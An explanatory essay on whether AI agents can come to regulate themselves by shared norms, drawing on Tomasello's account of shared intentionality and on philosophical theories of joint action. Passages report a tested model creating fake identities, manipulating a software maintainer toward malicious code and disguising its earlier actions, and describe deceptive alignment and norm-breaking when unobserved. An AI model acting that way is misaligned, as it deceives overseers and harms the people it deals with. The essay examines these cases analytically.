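# Whether AI agents can acquire normative rationality grounded in shared intentionality

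## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

People keep promises, share earnings and wait their turn partly because they hold one another to standards of conduct. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University who studies young children and great apes, traces this ability to shared intentionality, the capacity to hold goals, attention and knowledge jointly with others. On his account, humans differ from other animals in governing their own behaviour by standards that belong to a "we". Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now pursue tasks over many steps and deal with people and with each other, but they get their objectives from training, without growing up in a community. The question is whether such a system could come to regulate itself by shared standards, as people do, or would only predict and imitate the conduct that those standards produce. In *How to make artificial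 agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that efforts to make AI more human-like could profit from the study of biological agents, including the shared agencies that humans form through language.

Two freelance translators, for example, agree to translate a manual together, each doing half. The client pays the whole fee into one translator's account, and she keeps it. The other writes to her, "You can't do that." He is invoking a standard that he takes to cover both of them, and that would have covered him had the money gone into his account. He doesn't mean that keeping the money is impossible, since she has just done it. His message also gives her a chance to respond. She can pay him his half, apologise, or offer an excuse (the bank has frozen the account), and any of these concedes that he had grounds for complaint.

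Children make such complaints early. Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, reviews experiments in which two partners must pull together to bring a board with food on it within reach. When the food is clumped in the middle, the dominant chimpanzee typically takes all of it, and the collaboration breaks down over repeated trials. Three-year-old children in the same situation divide the food more or less equally on nearly every trial and can keep working together indefinitely. A child who receives one sweet while a partner receives five often protests, saying things like "It's not fair".

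Suppose an AI agent replaces the translator who received the fee. The agent is software that accepts jobs, collects payments and settles accounts for its owner. To act as a decent partner, it would have to work out from the agreement that half the money belongs to someone else. It would have to treat "You can't do that" as a claim about what it owes, not merely as a sign that the partner may leave or sue. It would then have to correct its conduct because the claim is justified, even when it could ignore the claim without any harm to itself. If the agent instead replaced the unpaid translator, it would have to recognise a breach of the agreement, where a simpler system would register only lost income, and apply the same standard to its own dealings. It would also need the standing to complain, which depends in part on whether the other translator regards it as a partner to whom she can owe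 anything.

### Agents, goals and feedback control

*Trust and Cooperation*, an essay that draws on Tomasello's work, describes an agent in the plainest sense as something that acts in particular situations to pursue goals.

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. In *How to Build a Normative Creature*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2025) treat goals as the most basic standards, because an organism that acts for a goal can succeed or fail at achieving it.

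Agents reach goals by feedback control, which means they act, compare the result with the goal, and correct. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and compares again. Tomasello and four colleagues (2005) borrowed this "control systems" approach from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, to describe intentional action in general. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency*, a blog summary of a chapter by Tomasello, describes the feedback loop in a joint task as running between the partners, so that either may correct the other. In the translators' case, "You can't do that" is the correcting step.

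Agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it down into seven capacities: representing the surroundings and one's own state, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, choosing between those actions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, and doing all this largely without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these capacities to a modest degree. Chai and Railton list joint planning and self-regulation in the light of norms separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. Showing that a system is a competent agent therefore doesn't settle the question about norms.

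Most AI agents now under discussion run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. The agent is this model running in a loop. The model receives a description of the task and proposes an action, such as searching a database or sending a message. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next step based on that result. As Chai and Railton observe, the humans who operate these systems still set most of the final goals, while the agents have latitude over sub-goals and plans.

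### What training rewards and what the system learns

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* recalls an older definition of an intelligent agent as a system capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. This definition suggests that the designer simply decides the objectives, but the designer of a trained system has less direct control over them.

A language model first learns to predict text. People often write about promises, unfairness and apologies, so the model learns a good deal about what they expect of one another. Developers then usually train the model by reward. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from an automatic test of whether the program runs correctly.

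For tasks without such a test, developers often rely on human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

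A rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and has a probability of about 0.88 of choosing an answer that leads by two points. The developers fit the scores to the raters' choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

A system's learned objective is what it comes to aim at through training. This may differ from the reward or the instructions its developers used. It need not be stated explicitly anywhere in the network, and researchers have to infer it largely from behaviour.

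There are two main reasons for the difference. The first is that the reward may fail to capture what the developers had in mind. For example, raters who cannot check an answer will reward one that looks correct. The second is that even a well-chosen reward leaves the objective underdetermined, because it scores only what the system does in the situations that come up in training. Imagine an agent that trains on thousands of shared translation jobs, in all of which the partner can see what the client paid, and that earns a high reward whenever it divides the fee as agreed. The agent would score equally well whether its objective was to divide the fee as agreed, to do so only when the partner can see the payment, or just to avoid complaints. These objectives would lead to different behavior only when a client pays in private. *Trust and Cooperation* makes the general point that an agent's actions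 and situation together give some information about its goals. That information may not be enough to settle which goal the agent has.

### Conventions, social norms and sanctions

The standard that the unpaid translator invoked is a social norm, which differs from a convention. The entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes conventions as practices that help strangers within a group to coordinate and to which individuals just conform. The words of a language are conventions in this sense. With social norms, members of the group must also see to it that others conform. A translator who delivers files in an unusual format breaks a convention and causes inconvenience. If she keeps her partner's money, she violates a norm, and he, and perhaps everyone who hears of it, has a reason to object. A convention can become a norm if the group begins to enforce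 it.

A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group hold one another to, whether or not it appears in any law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes among its examples rules against theft and promise-breaking, and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Some standards also gain force from a particular agreement. The translators had made a joint commitment, a mutual undertaking that entitles each party to rebuke the other for failing in her role.

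A sanction is any expression of social approval or disapproval, such as thanks, praise, a frown, a message reading "You can't do that", or a legal penalty. Tomasello emphasises that protest gives an uncooperative partner the chance to correct her behaviour voluntarily, and that the ultimate sanction is exclusion, when nobody will take her as a partner any more. An agent can treat protest or exclusion as a disadvantage to weigh against the gains from a breach, or as a judgement on its conduct that may be correct.

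This difference separates the kinds of rationality the question concerns. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, given what one perceives and expects. Reflective rationality is monitoring and revising one's own decision-making, for instance by asking why a plan is failing. Normative rationality is regulating one's conduct by standards one takes to bind oneself and others as members of a "we". The translator who keeps the fee may be excellent at the first two. She may have chosen her moment well and thought hard about her plan's weak points.

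### Three questions

The question of whether an AI agent can acquire normative rationality includes at least three narrower ones. The first is whether it can track norms, which means adjusting its conduct to match when a norm changes, whatever its motive. The second is whether it can accept norms, which means treating them as reasons for its own conduct and as grounds for criticising anyone who breaches them, itself included. The third is whether it can take part in the practices that create and maintain norms, in which participants correct one another and answer for what they do.

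The answers can differ because even people can have some of these abilities without the others. A traveller who thinks the local queueing rules are absurd may still follow them all and adjust at once when they change, so she tracks the norm without accepting it. Someone who has been away from home for decades may sincerely accept her community's rules of courtesy and fail to notice that they have changed. A person who lives alone by a monastery's rule, using a copy of the text, accepts the standard but takes no part in the practice that maintains it, because no monk will ever correct her or answer to her.

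Taking part also requires something from the other people involved. *Instrumental Robots* contrasts two people who go for a walk together with two who happen to walk next to each other. An onlooker might see no difference in their movements. Accounts of shared agency agree that the people who go for a walk together need a shared intention, but disagree about what that involves. Likewise, an AI agent and a human could divide a job and a fee without any problems, and yet they might not have done anything together.

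In children, the corresponding abilities develop in close connection. Tomasello (2025), in *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, reports that norms influence children from birth, but that children begin to understand them as norms, and to enforce them on others, only between the ages of three and five. By the end of that period, they can create new norms, in the form of rules for a game, and regard them as binding on everyone involved. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing about norms before it interacts with anyone, so children's development is a poor guide to which of these abilities it will have, or in what order.

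All three questions matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend or value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) reports relatively clear agreement among technical researchers that AI agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. An owner who tells an agent to increase his income from translation will probably not think to add that it must not keep other people's fees. Agents also need to decide soundly in situations that nobody foresaw. Norms fill in much of what instructions leave out, if the agent can track them. Norms also change, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) criticises existing preference-learning approaches for assuming that human preferences stay fixed.

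Tracking may still be fragile if it rests on the wrong objective. Suppose the fee is 1,000 euros, so keeping the partner's half brings in an extra 500, but losing the partner would cost 2,000 in future work. An agent that aims only at income and puts the chance of discovery at 90 per cent expects to lose 1,800 in future work if it keeps the money, so it pays the partner. If the chance of discovery falls to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 200, less than the 500 gained, and the agent keeps the money. It predicts the norm equally well in both cases, but prediction alone gives it no motive to comply. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* describes a more serious version of this problem, "deceptive alignment", in which an agent internalises misaligned goals and strategically behaves well while humans oversee it, for example during training and evaluation, in order to seek power when oversight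 is reduced.

An agent that accepted the norm would have a reason to pay even when it was unlikely to be caught not paying. Acceptance would not guarantee good conduct, since people break norms they sincerely accept. An agent that accepted a bad or outdated norm might also be harder to correct than one that merely adapted to its surroundings. Whether an AI agent can be a party to the practice also affects who answers for a breach. If it cannot, then when the unpaid translator writes "You can't do that" to an AI agent, only the owner who deployed it or the company that trained it could owe him a reply.

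## Instrumental and reflective rationality

The translator who kept her partner's fee may have had both instrumental and reflective rationality. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello traces these abilities to animals that lived long before humans and their shared standards. If AI agents already have both, better planning and self-checking will not by themselves give them normative rationality, just as they did not give it to the translator. If AI agents lack either one, the case for crediting them with any later kind of rationality is weak, because in Tomasello's account each kind of control builds on the earlier ones.

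### Tiers of control

Natural selection cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so some organisms work as feedback control systems. Tomasello distinguishes four types of agency, which appeared one after another on the line that led to humans. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, and early mammals were intentional ones. Rational agency came with the early apes, and shared agency only with early humans. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) attributes the differences to the architecture each type of agent uses to regulate itself.

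A lizard is an example of the simplest type of agent. It sees an insect, strikes, and strikes again if it misses. Mammals such as squirrels also have an executive tier that supervises the processes carrying out the action. A squirrel at the end of a branch can stop itself from jumping and take another route. Great apes have a reflective tier above that. emptywheel's *Great Apes As Rational Agents*, a summary of the fifth chapter of Tomasello's book, quotes his description of this tier's function: "to monitor, troubleshoot, and intervene in processes of executive decision-making".

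| Type of agency | Living example | What the control system does | Kind of rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Corrects action against a goal | Instrumental, in a simple form |
| Intentional | Squirrels, cats | Supervises action through an executive tier | Instrumental |
| Rational | Great apes | Monitors executive decisions through a reflective tier | Instrumental and reflective |
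| Shared, or socially normative | Humans | Regulates conduct by shared standards | Instrumental, reflective and normative |

The names in the first column are Tomasello's, though the name for humans varies. He uses "shared agency" in his abstract for *The Evolution of Agency* and discusses socially normative agency in his chapter on humans. *Tomasello's Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency*, a teaching page from OpenEvo, uses "normative agents" and adds a category of animate actors that are not agents. The names in the last column do not come from his list of types, although the book does use "reflective" to describe a tier of control. "Rational" can mislead because Tomasello reserves it for great apes, even though a lizard that strikes again after a miss is already adjusting its means to a goal. An AI agent could therefore have instrumental rationality and still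 fall well short of what he calls a rational agent.

Tomasello's *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024) applies the approach to children. Infants are goal-directed agents from birth, and their abilities change over the first years as their cognitive architecture for deciding and acting matures. He argues that learning alone cannot explain the change, because children could then learn anything at any age. If the same held for AI agents, training a model on more text about self-control or fairness would not give it a tier that its architecture lacked.

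Language models give some reason to doubt that it holds. As Chai and Railton recall, many theorists in the 1960s thought that only innate, rule-governed structures could explain how people produce and understand an open-ended range of sentences. Large models trained from scratch then produced fluent text without such structures. Their training differs fundamentally from the way humans acquire language, so we can infer little about children from this success. But it suggests that an ability can depend on a special architecture in one kind of learner and not in another.

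Some biologists think the scale starts too high. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that agency has levels but argues that there is no reason to begin with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also show sophisticated behaviour. Its more serious objection is that Tomasello deals only with psychological agency, which always presupposes a living organism whose own activity makes it possible. If that is right, an engineer who copied the tiers in software would leave out the organism's activity, which every natural example has had.

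### The block that would not stand

The evidence for a reflective tier in apes includes an experiment, described by emptywheel, in which experimenters rewarded apes for setting blocks on end. They then added a block with a hidden weight that kept it from standing. The apes often picked out this block and inspected it carefully. Tomasello interprets this as the apes using their reflective tier to find out why a method that worked for most blocks was failing for this one.

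The behaviour also has a simpler explanation. An ape that has stood up many blocks expects the next one to stand, and when it falls, the surprise could draw the ape's attention to the block. The ape would then be examining the block, not its own decision-making. An executive tier that responds to surprise could produce the behaviour.

Two changes to the design would help separate these explanations. The experimenters could add a block that looks odd but stands up normally. If apes inspected it just as much, novelty would explain the inspection. The experimenters could also check whether apes begin to test the balance of new blocks before trying to stand them up. An ape that did this would have changed how it decides, which is much closer to what the reflective tier is supposed to do.

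Other findings in the chapter provide stronger evidence for one of the two abilities than for the other. In one experiment, a chimpanzee sees food go into one of two cups but cannot see which. When the experimenter shakes the empty cup, the chimpanzee chooses the other one. This requires inferring from the silence that the shaken cup is empty, but it does not require the chimpanzee to monitor its own reasoning. Wild chimpanzees likewise show skill in choosing and making means when they strip the leaves from a twig so that it fits into a termite hole.

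An experiment on vision comes closer to self-access. Chimpanzees learned from their own experience which covers they could see through. They did not seem to use this knowledge when they only had to follow an experimenter's gaze, but they did use it when competing with him for food, which he took away if he could see them reaching for it. The experimenters concluded that the chimpanzees had inferred from their own experience what a competitor could see. The contrast between the two tasks suggests that apes may have an ability but show it only when it benefits them. Similarly, a negative result from an AI agent may not mean that it lacks the ability being tested.

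### Tomasello's diagnosis of current AI

Tomasello's 2025 article on making artificial agents more like natural ones applies this evolutionary sequence to AI. According to its abstract, the species on the line to humans used a series of increasingly complex, "qualitatively distinct" architectures, and humans then formed shared agencies coordinated through language. For AI developers, this favours adding new forms of control over simply enlarging the models. Language also comes last in the sequence, whereas developers of language models start with language and then build goal pursuit and error correction around it.

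Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* attributes a blunter argument to the article: a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent because it has a feedback loop, whereas a language model is "stimulus-driven" because it responds to prompts and maintains no goals of its own. The wiki gives no quotation for "stimulus-driven", and neither that phrase nor the thermostat appears in the article's abstract. The wording therefore cannot safely be attributed to Tomasello, but the argument is still worth testing.

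It is fair to a model that answers one question and stops. The user asks the question, decides whether the answer will do and, if not, asks again, so any correction comes from the user.

Agents that work on long tasks, by contrast, act in a loop. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency (2026)* describes systems to which a user delegates a goal, sometimes only partly specified. They keep working until they achieve it, get stuck, reach something unsafe or outside their authority, or find that the goal is no longer worth pursuing. They repeatedly call tools, store information about the state of the work and verify results. A translation agent might translate a chapter, check for missing sentences, find four, translate them and check again. On the wiki's account, this kind of loop makes the thermostat an agent.

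Whether the label "stimulus-driven" fits depends on whether it is applied to a language model or to an agent built on one. The model inside an agent is still stimulus-driven, since it receives text and produces text at each step and does nothing between steps. But the agent as a whole can have a feedback loop, just as a thermostat does even though its temperature sensor only reacts to heat. The diagnosis therefore fails for many of the agents now in use. According to the wiki, Tomasello himself concedes that AI systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might become goal-directed.

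Closing the loop does not guarantee that an agent will pursue its goal reliably. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, warns that developers cannot combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behaviour to emerge. Animals stay coherent over long periods while balancing competing objectives. A fox, for example, has to find food, avoid dogs and keep warm in the same hour. A software agent usually has one assignment and a set of constraints, so success at long assignments is only partial evidence that it could balance competing objectives in this way.

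### Planning and the seven capacities

Chai and Railton's seven capacities allow a more precise description of what agents have. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find and buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. The agent might look up showings, read reviews, consider what it has learned about the user's tastes and buy the ticket, without prompting for the intermediate steps. It has a goal and represents the situation well enough to predict how the options compare and to choose between them. It also plans, because it works out what information it needs before buying anything.

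An agent's capacity to learn from unexpected outcomes is limited. It can adjust within a task. If a payment fails, for example, the error message becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its next step. But many models do not change permanently as a result, because their parameters are fixed in training, before anyone uses them. Chai and Railton point to recent methods of "test-time training" that let agents adapt while they carry out a task, which would reduce this limitation.

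Autonomy is limited as well, since users still set most final goals. Chai and Railton do not think external goal-setting is part of the concept of agency. Natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible when circumstances change. An agent that could only buy tickets would be useless to a user who would rather stay at home.

A system can be excellent at choosing means to an end while having few other abilities. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and developed a detailed way of evaluating positions that led it to novel moves. Chai and Railton report that its developers found it played better as they removed human input. AlphaZero was highly instrumentally rational within those games, but it did not need to consider why an opponent might object to a move.

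Agents based on language models have a far wider range than chess programs, which brings problems that don't arise in chess. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a case from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models. During cyber-security testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software and created several fake identities. It tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code, and when someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

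Fourie treats the case as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach its assigned goal. A single test can show what a model is able to do, though not how often it does it. Here each step prepared the next, which is hard to explain as a reaction to the latest prompt. The model also adjusted its plan when an obstacle appeared, which shows skill in choosing means, but it showed no sign of restraint about deceiving the maintainer.

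Chai and Railton consider it an open question how close agents based on language models can get to genuine logical or counterfactual reasoning, and they call current models' ability to answer "What if?" questions relatively shallow. But instrumental rationality comes in degrees, and people also plan badly when a problem requires them to imagine many alternatives.

### Checking the work and checking oneself

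A thermostat corrects the temperature but never considers whether its sensor is faulty. Reflective rationality starts with the second sort of correction, and a small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a translation agent puts the chance of a serious error in a finished chapter at 2 per cent. An error would cost its owner 400 euros, and a second check costs 10. The expected loss from skipping the check is

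0.02 × 400 = 8 euros,

so the agent skips it. The client then returns 3 of the last 20 chapters because of serious errors. A reflective agent would take this as evidence about its own judgement. If it raised its estimate to 15 per cent, the expected loss would be 60 euros and checking would be worth the cost. It might also look for the cause and discover that the glossary had dropped out of its working notes halfway through the manual. Even so, it would be checking only because errors are expensive, and it would need no standard that binds it and anyone else together.

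Agents already do much of this kind of work. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* lists "reflective self-evaluation" among the functions of current agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work, and describes the resulting systems as capable of thinking about their own thinking. The function does not require that ability. A framework can prompt a model to criticise its draft and then revise it, but the model could do both by checking the draft itself, without representing anything about how it made the draft or monitoring the decisions that led to it.

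The location of the control also matters. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI (2026)* contrasts brains, where prediction operates inside layered feedback controllers that are calibrated by the consequences of action, with agents based on language models. In these agents, much of the control, including the record of where the task stands, sits outside the model in the surrounding software, or "runtime". The developer of the translation agent could, for example, add a runtime rule that every chapter gets a second check once three have been returned. The agent would then behave like the reflective agent in the example, but the developer would have done the reflecting in advance.

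This does not disqualify agents altogether. Surgeons and pilots don't become less rational by using checklists that other people wrote. They can also notice that a checklist is causing mistakes and change it, or at least complain about it. The corresponding question for an agent is whether it can find fault with its own procedure and replace it, including the parts its developers put in the runtime. An agent that may edit its plan but not its checking rules has only part of this ability.

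A version of the block experiment could test AI agents for reflective rationality. An agent converts documents with a tool that has worked twenty times in a row. The experimenter then makes the tool return an old document under a new name. One agent delivers the old document or runs the converter repeatedly. Another compares the input with the output, concludes that the tool is at fault and stops relying on it for the rest of the job. The second agent has changed the way it decides, which is what a more demanding experiment would look for in the apes.

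The model may be imitating the form of the many accounts in its training data of people tracking down software faults. The experimenter could check this by deleting the diagnosis from the agent's working text. If the agent then goes back to relying on the tool, the diagnosis was guiding its behaviour. If nothing changes, either the diagnosis had no effect or the agent stored the lesson somewhere else. Chai and Railton report that researchers have shown that models perform significantly better when they generate explicit chains of reasoning, which offers some support for the view that such text affects behaviour. But a chain of reasoning can improve an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

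Better self-monitoring would probably require a model of oneself. Chai and Railton cite a principle of control theory that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates and of its own capacity to affect that process. A neural network could in principle acquire such a self-model and use it to assess which of its internal processes tend to cause harm or benefit. They see this as the possible beginnings of access consciousness, the capacity to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action, whether or not those states feel like anything. Similarly, emptywheel takes the reflective tier to give apes access to their own mental processes. Chai and Railton also say that nobody has yet worked out what the "self" of an AI agent is or what unifies it. In the translation example, it is unclear whether the agent's record of 3 errors in 20 describes the model,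 the model with its notes, or the whole system including the converter.

### Whether language models are agents at all

All of this assumes that AI agents are in fact agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies (2025)* calls the discourse about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". On this view, a language model is a cultural and social technology that people use to organise and pass on what they know. This description fits a model that someone consults better than one that runs in a loop and makes purchases, because taking actions raises questions that tools for finding information normally don't.

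Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, have a more detailed argument. On the formulation that Fourie gives, a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: the system sets its own boundaries through its activity, and does not depend on an observer to draw them.
- Normativity: the system's own conditions of existence determine what counts as going well or badly for it.
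- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with the environment.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It maintains its own membrane, it dies if it fails to find food, and it swims towards sugar. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that a language model fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the third. The model is not a product of its own activity, and its activity does not directly affect it. It generates no norms or goals of its own. It is not the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. The paper calls it an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, which can take part in purposeful tasks without having any purpose of its own.

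Tool-using agents weaken part of this case. An agent that searches, writes to people and follows up on their replies does regulate its exchanges with the environment, although someone has to start it. Its activity also affects its later behaviour through the notes and files it keeps. But keeping notes is much less than building and maintaining oneself. Tool use also doesn't affect the point about normativity, because the model would go on existing exactly as before even if the translation agent lost every client and its owner were worse off.

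Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, reaches a similar verdict without tying it to biology. He argues that AI agents and organisms, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes, but that AI agents currently act for purposes others impose on them, while organisms act for their own. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and sees tiny hints of this already. An enactivist who holds that only a living body can meet the conditions would agree with him about current systems but disagree about future ones.

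Defenders of artificial agency can accept much of this. *Interrogating artificial agency* considers the view that digital agency is parasitic on human agency because machines act on behalf of people and institutions, and notes that machines can act even on this view. The article also discusses the objection that an agent must act for reasons and therefore must understand something. A possible reply is that some primitive actions do not require reasons or a mind. This may justify calling machines agents, but it does little to show that they have reflective rationality, since asking why a plan is failing is hardly a primitive action.

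Fourie reports a less demanding test from the philosopher Christian List, who counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Firms, courts and states qualify, because social scientists could not make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents. The same reasoning applies to the model that created fake identities, since its next move would be easier to predict from what it was trying to achieve than from its individual parameters.

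These definitions describe different things. Instrumental rationality does not require that an agent's goals come from the agent itself. A translator may choose her methods well even if she finds the manual she is working on boring. By that standard, many current AI agents are instrumentally rational within the tasks people delegate to them, though they are weaker at long-term learning and at balancing several goals. The enactivist argument undermines this conclusion only if we add the requirement that a goal matter to the agent's own survival, which is not part of the ordinary idea of choosing means.

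AI agents show some reflective rationality. They detect errors, look for causes and revise plans, though some of this work happens in the model and some in software that developers wrote in advance. There is little evidence so far about how well agents judge their own reliability or replace a faulty procedure that someone else gave them. The evidence on apes is open to a similar doubt, so comparing agents with apes does not clearly establish when an agent would have reached Tomasello's reflective tier.

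The dispute about purposes matters more when the agent owes it to somebody to meet the standard. A system can find a sentence missing from a translation without caring about translation. It is less obvious that it could accept a complaint about the other translator's fee if it does nothing for a purpose of its own. Enactivist normativity would not be enough for this either, since a bacterium has it and owes nobody anything.

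## Joint and collective intentionality

Tomasello's account of norms starts with a simpler ability, that of doing something together. The translator, for example, owed her partner half the fee because they had taken on the manual together. Tomasello calls this ability joint intentionality when it is between particular partners in a particular activity, and collective intentionality when it extends across a whole group, including strangers.

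### Joint goals

Suppose Nora and Sam share a house that needs painting outside. Each may want it painted and know that the other does too, without their having a joint goal. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, point out that two people who both want a box open, and know this about each other, might compete to open it.

Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, sets out the three conditions that Tomasello gives in his 2014 book *A Natural History of Human Thinking*. Applied to the house, they are:

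1. Nora has the goal of painting the house together with Sam.
2. Sam has the goal of painting the house together with Nora.
3. They both know, in common ground, that they have these goals.

Nora's and Sam's goals each include painting the house together. Tomasello and colleagues offer a test for whether a goal includes who performs the action, using a child who is about to cut open a box with her new scissors. If someone else opens the box first, she will be pleased if she only wanted it open and unhappy if she wanted to open it herself. Likewise, if a contractor painted the house overnight as a gift, Nora would have reason for regret only if her goal had been to paint it with Sam. She also wants Sam to share the goal, which he would not do if his mother had forced him to help.

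Each partner also has a role. Sam steadies the ladder while Nora paints under the roof. Each needs some understanding of both roles, which Tomasello and colleagues call a "bird's-eye view" of the activity, so that they can swap places or help each other. Sam can hand Nora a new tin of paint because he knows what her part requires.

### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties know together, each knowing that the others know it too. It can be written as a series. Let p be the fact that Nora and Sam both want to paint the house together, N(p) mean "Nora knows that p", and S(p) mean "Sam knows that p". Common ground then requires

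N(p) and S(p),

N(S(p)) and S(N(p)),

N(S(N(p))) and S(N(S(p))),

and so on without end.

The higher levels can make a practical difference. Suppose Nora leaves Sam a note that moves the work from Saturday to Sunday. She watches through the window as he reads it, but he doesn't notice her. Both know about the change, and Nora knows that Sam knows, but Sam doesn't know that she knows. He may therefore expect her to get up early on Saturday in case he missed the note.

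Nobody computes the whole series, which would take forever, and people seldom need even the third line. If Nora tells Sam about the change face to face, each can see that the other has taken it in, and that event supports every line at once. They have to work out a line only when something puts it in doubt. According to Satne, Tomasello accepts that common ground can usually replace this sort of reasoning, but he thinks the fact that people return to such reasoning in cases of conflict reveals an underlying recursive structure.

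Some of Tomasello's critics doubt that infants have any such structure. In *A History of Emerging Modes?*, Schmitz proposes that people who act together experience each other as "co-subjects", fellow participants in a situation, without first assuming anything about each other's minds. In *Response to Commentators*, his 2016 reply to Schmitz and three other critics, Tomasello calls this idea congenial and admits that he used the word "assumption" without thinking. He still expects that a recursive step, such as "he sees me seeing the banana", came between individual and shared intentionality in evolution, though he counts this among his unsolved problems.

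### Three accounts of painting a house

Philosophers disagree about what makes painting a house something that Nora and Sam do together. Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. Nora and Sam each intend that they paint the house, and that they do so through sub-plans that mesh, meaning that the sub-plans can be carried out together. If Nora insists on red walls and Sam on blue, their sub-plans conflict, and they lack a shared cooperative activity even if the walls end up painted. If Nora wants cheap paint and Sam wants paint from a particular shop, their sub-plans differ but can mesh, because the shop may sell cheap paint. Nora and Sam must also respond to each other's intentions and actions, support each other's efforts, and have common knowledge of their commitment.

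These conditions are functional, meaning they concern what a partner's mental states do. An artificial painter could meet them if it had states that kept it to the shared plan, changed its sub-plan when Nora changed hers, and led it to help when she got stuck. An experimenter could test much of this by having Nora move to the back wall without warning and seeing whether the machine brought the ladder round. The test would not settle the earlier dispute about whether a machine has purposes of its own, because Bratman's conditions presuppose that each partner can have intentions.

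Suppose Sam stops coming on Wednesday, with half the walls done. If he no longer intends to paint the house, one of Bratman's conditions has lapsed and the shared intention has ended. Sam may have treated Nora badly, but on Bratman's account that is a separate matter. Margaret Gilbert thinks the obligation to Nora is part of the shared activity itself. When Nora asked "Shall we paint the house?" and Sam answered "Sure", they made a joint commitment, as the translators did. It obligates each of them to the other and gives each the right to rebuke the other for breaking it. Neither can cancel it alone, so Sam needs Nora's consent to stop.

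Under Gilbert's conditions, an artificial painter would have to be capable of owing Nora its work; doing the work reliably would not be enough. The machine would also be entitled to rebuke Nora for walking off, and she would need its consent to end the job. This is hard to reconcile with the view of people who use machines today, who think they may switch them off whenever they like.

Gilbert does not think the obligations of a joint commitment are moral. Tomasello (2018), in *Response to commentators*, finds this "baffling", because a person who invites a partner to rely on him and then drops out has knowingly harmed her. If Gilbert is right, an artificial partner might enter a joint commitment without being a moral agent. On Tomasello's view it could not, because anyone who enters such a commitment is already responsible for the harm that breaking it would cause.

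John Searle takes "We are painting the house" to express a basic kind of intention, a we-intention, that cannot be reduced to any set of "I" intentions and beliefs. He imagines business graduates who each pursue their own interests, believing that this will serve humanity and that their classmates are doing the same. They have matching aims and know about one another, but they are not serving humanity together, as they would be if they had made a pact to serve it this way. Searle directed the example at an earlier analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. It is less effective against Bratman's account, because the graduates do not adjust their plans to each other or help each other, as that account requires.

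Searle also holds that we-intentions exist only in individual minds. Nora could therefore have one even if Sam were only humouring her, though she would be wrong about Sam. So a machine would not acquire a we-intention just because Nora had one about the two of them. The machine would need its own, and it could pass every test of meshing plans and still lack one, which makes Searle's requirement the hardest of the three to check.

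Tomasello borrows from all three philosophers but adopts none of their accounts whole. He explains in the 2016 reply that he often takes a single idea from a philosopher and modifies it. His joint goal is close to Bratman's analysis, but the joint commitment that keeps partners from abandoning the goal when tempted is Gilbert's. An AI agent could thus satisfy the three conditions for a joint goal, interpreted functionally, and still not be a partner in the sense Tomasello's account of norms requires.

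### From one partner to a whole group

Tomasello dates the beginnings of joint intentionality to about nine months of age, when babies start to do things with an adult that involve an object, such as building a tower of blocks. If the adult stops playing, the babies hand over a toy or gesture to restart the game. From about 14 months they sometimes take the adult's turn, which suggests they understand both roles. Tomasello and colleagues themselves call the evidence for shared goals at nine months "less than fully compelling".

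They also describe an experiment on roles. An adult held out a basket so that the child could put a toy in it. He then put the basket in front of the child and kept the toy. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked at him in anticipation. A child who had learned only her own part would have had no reason to do this.

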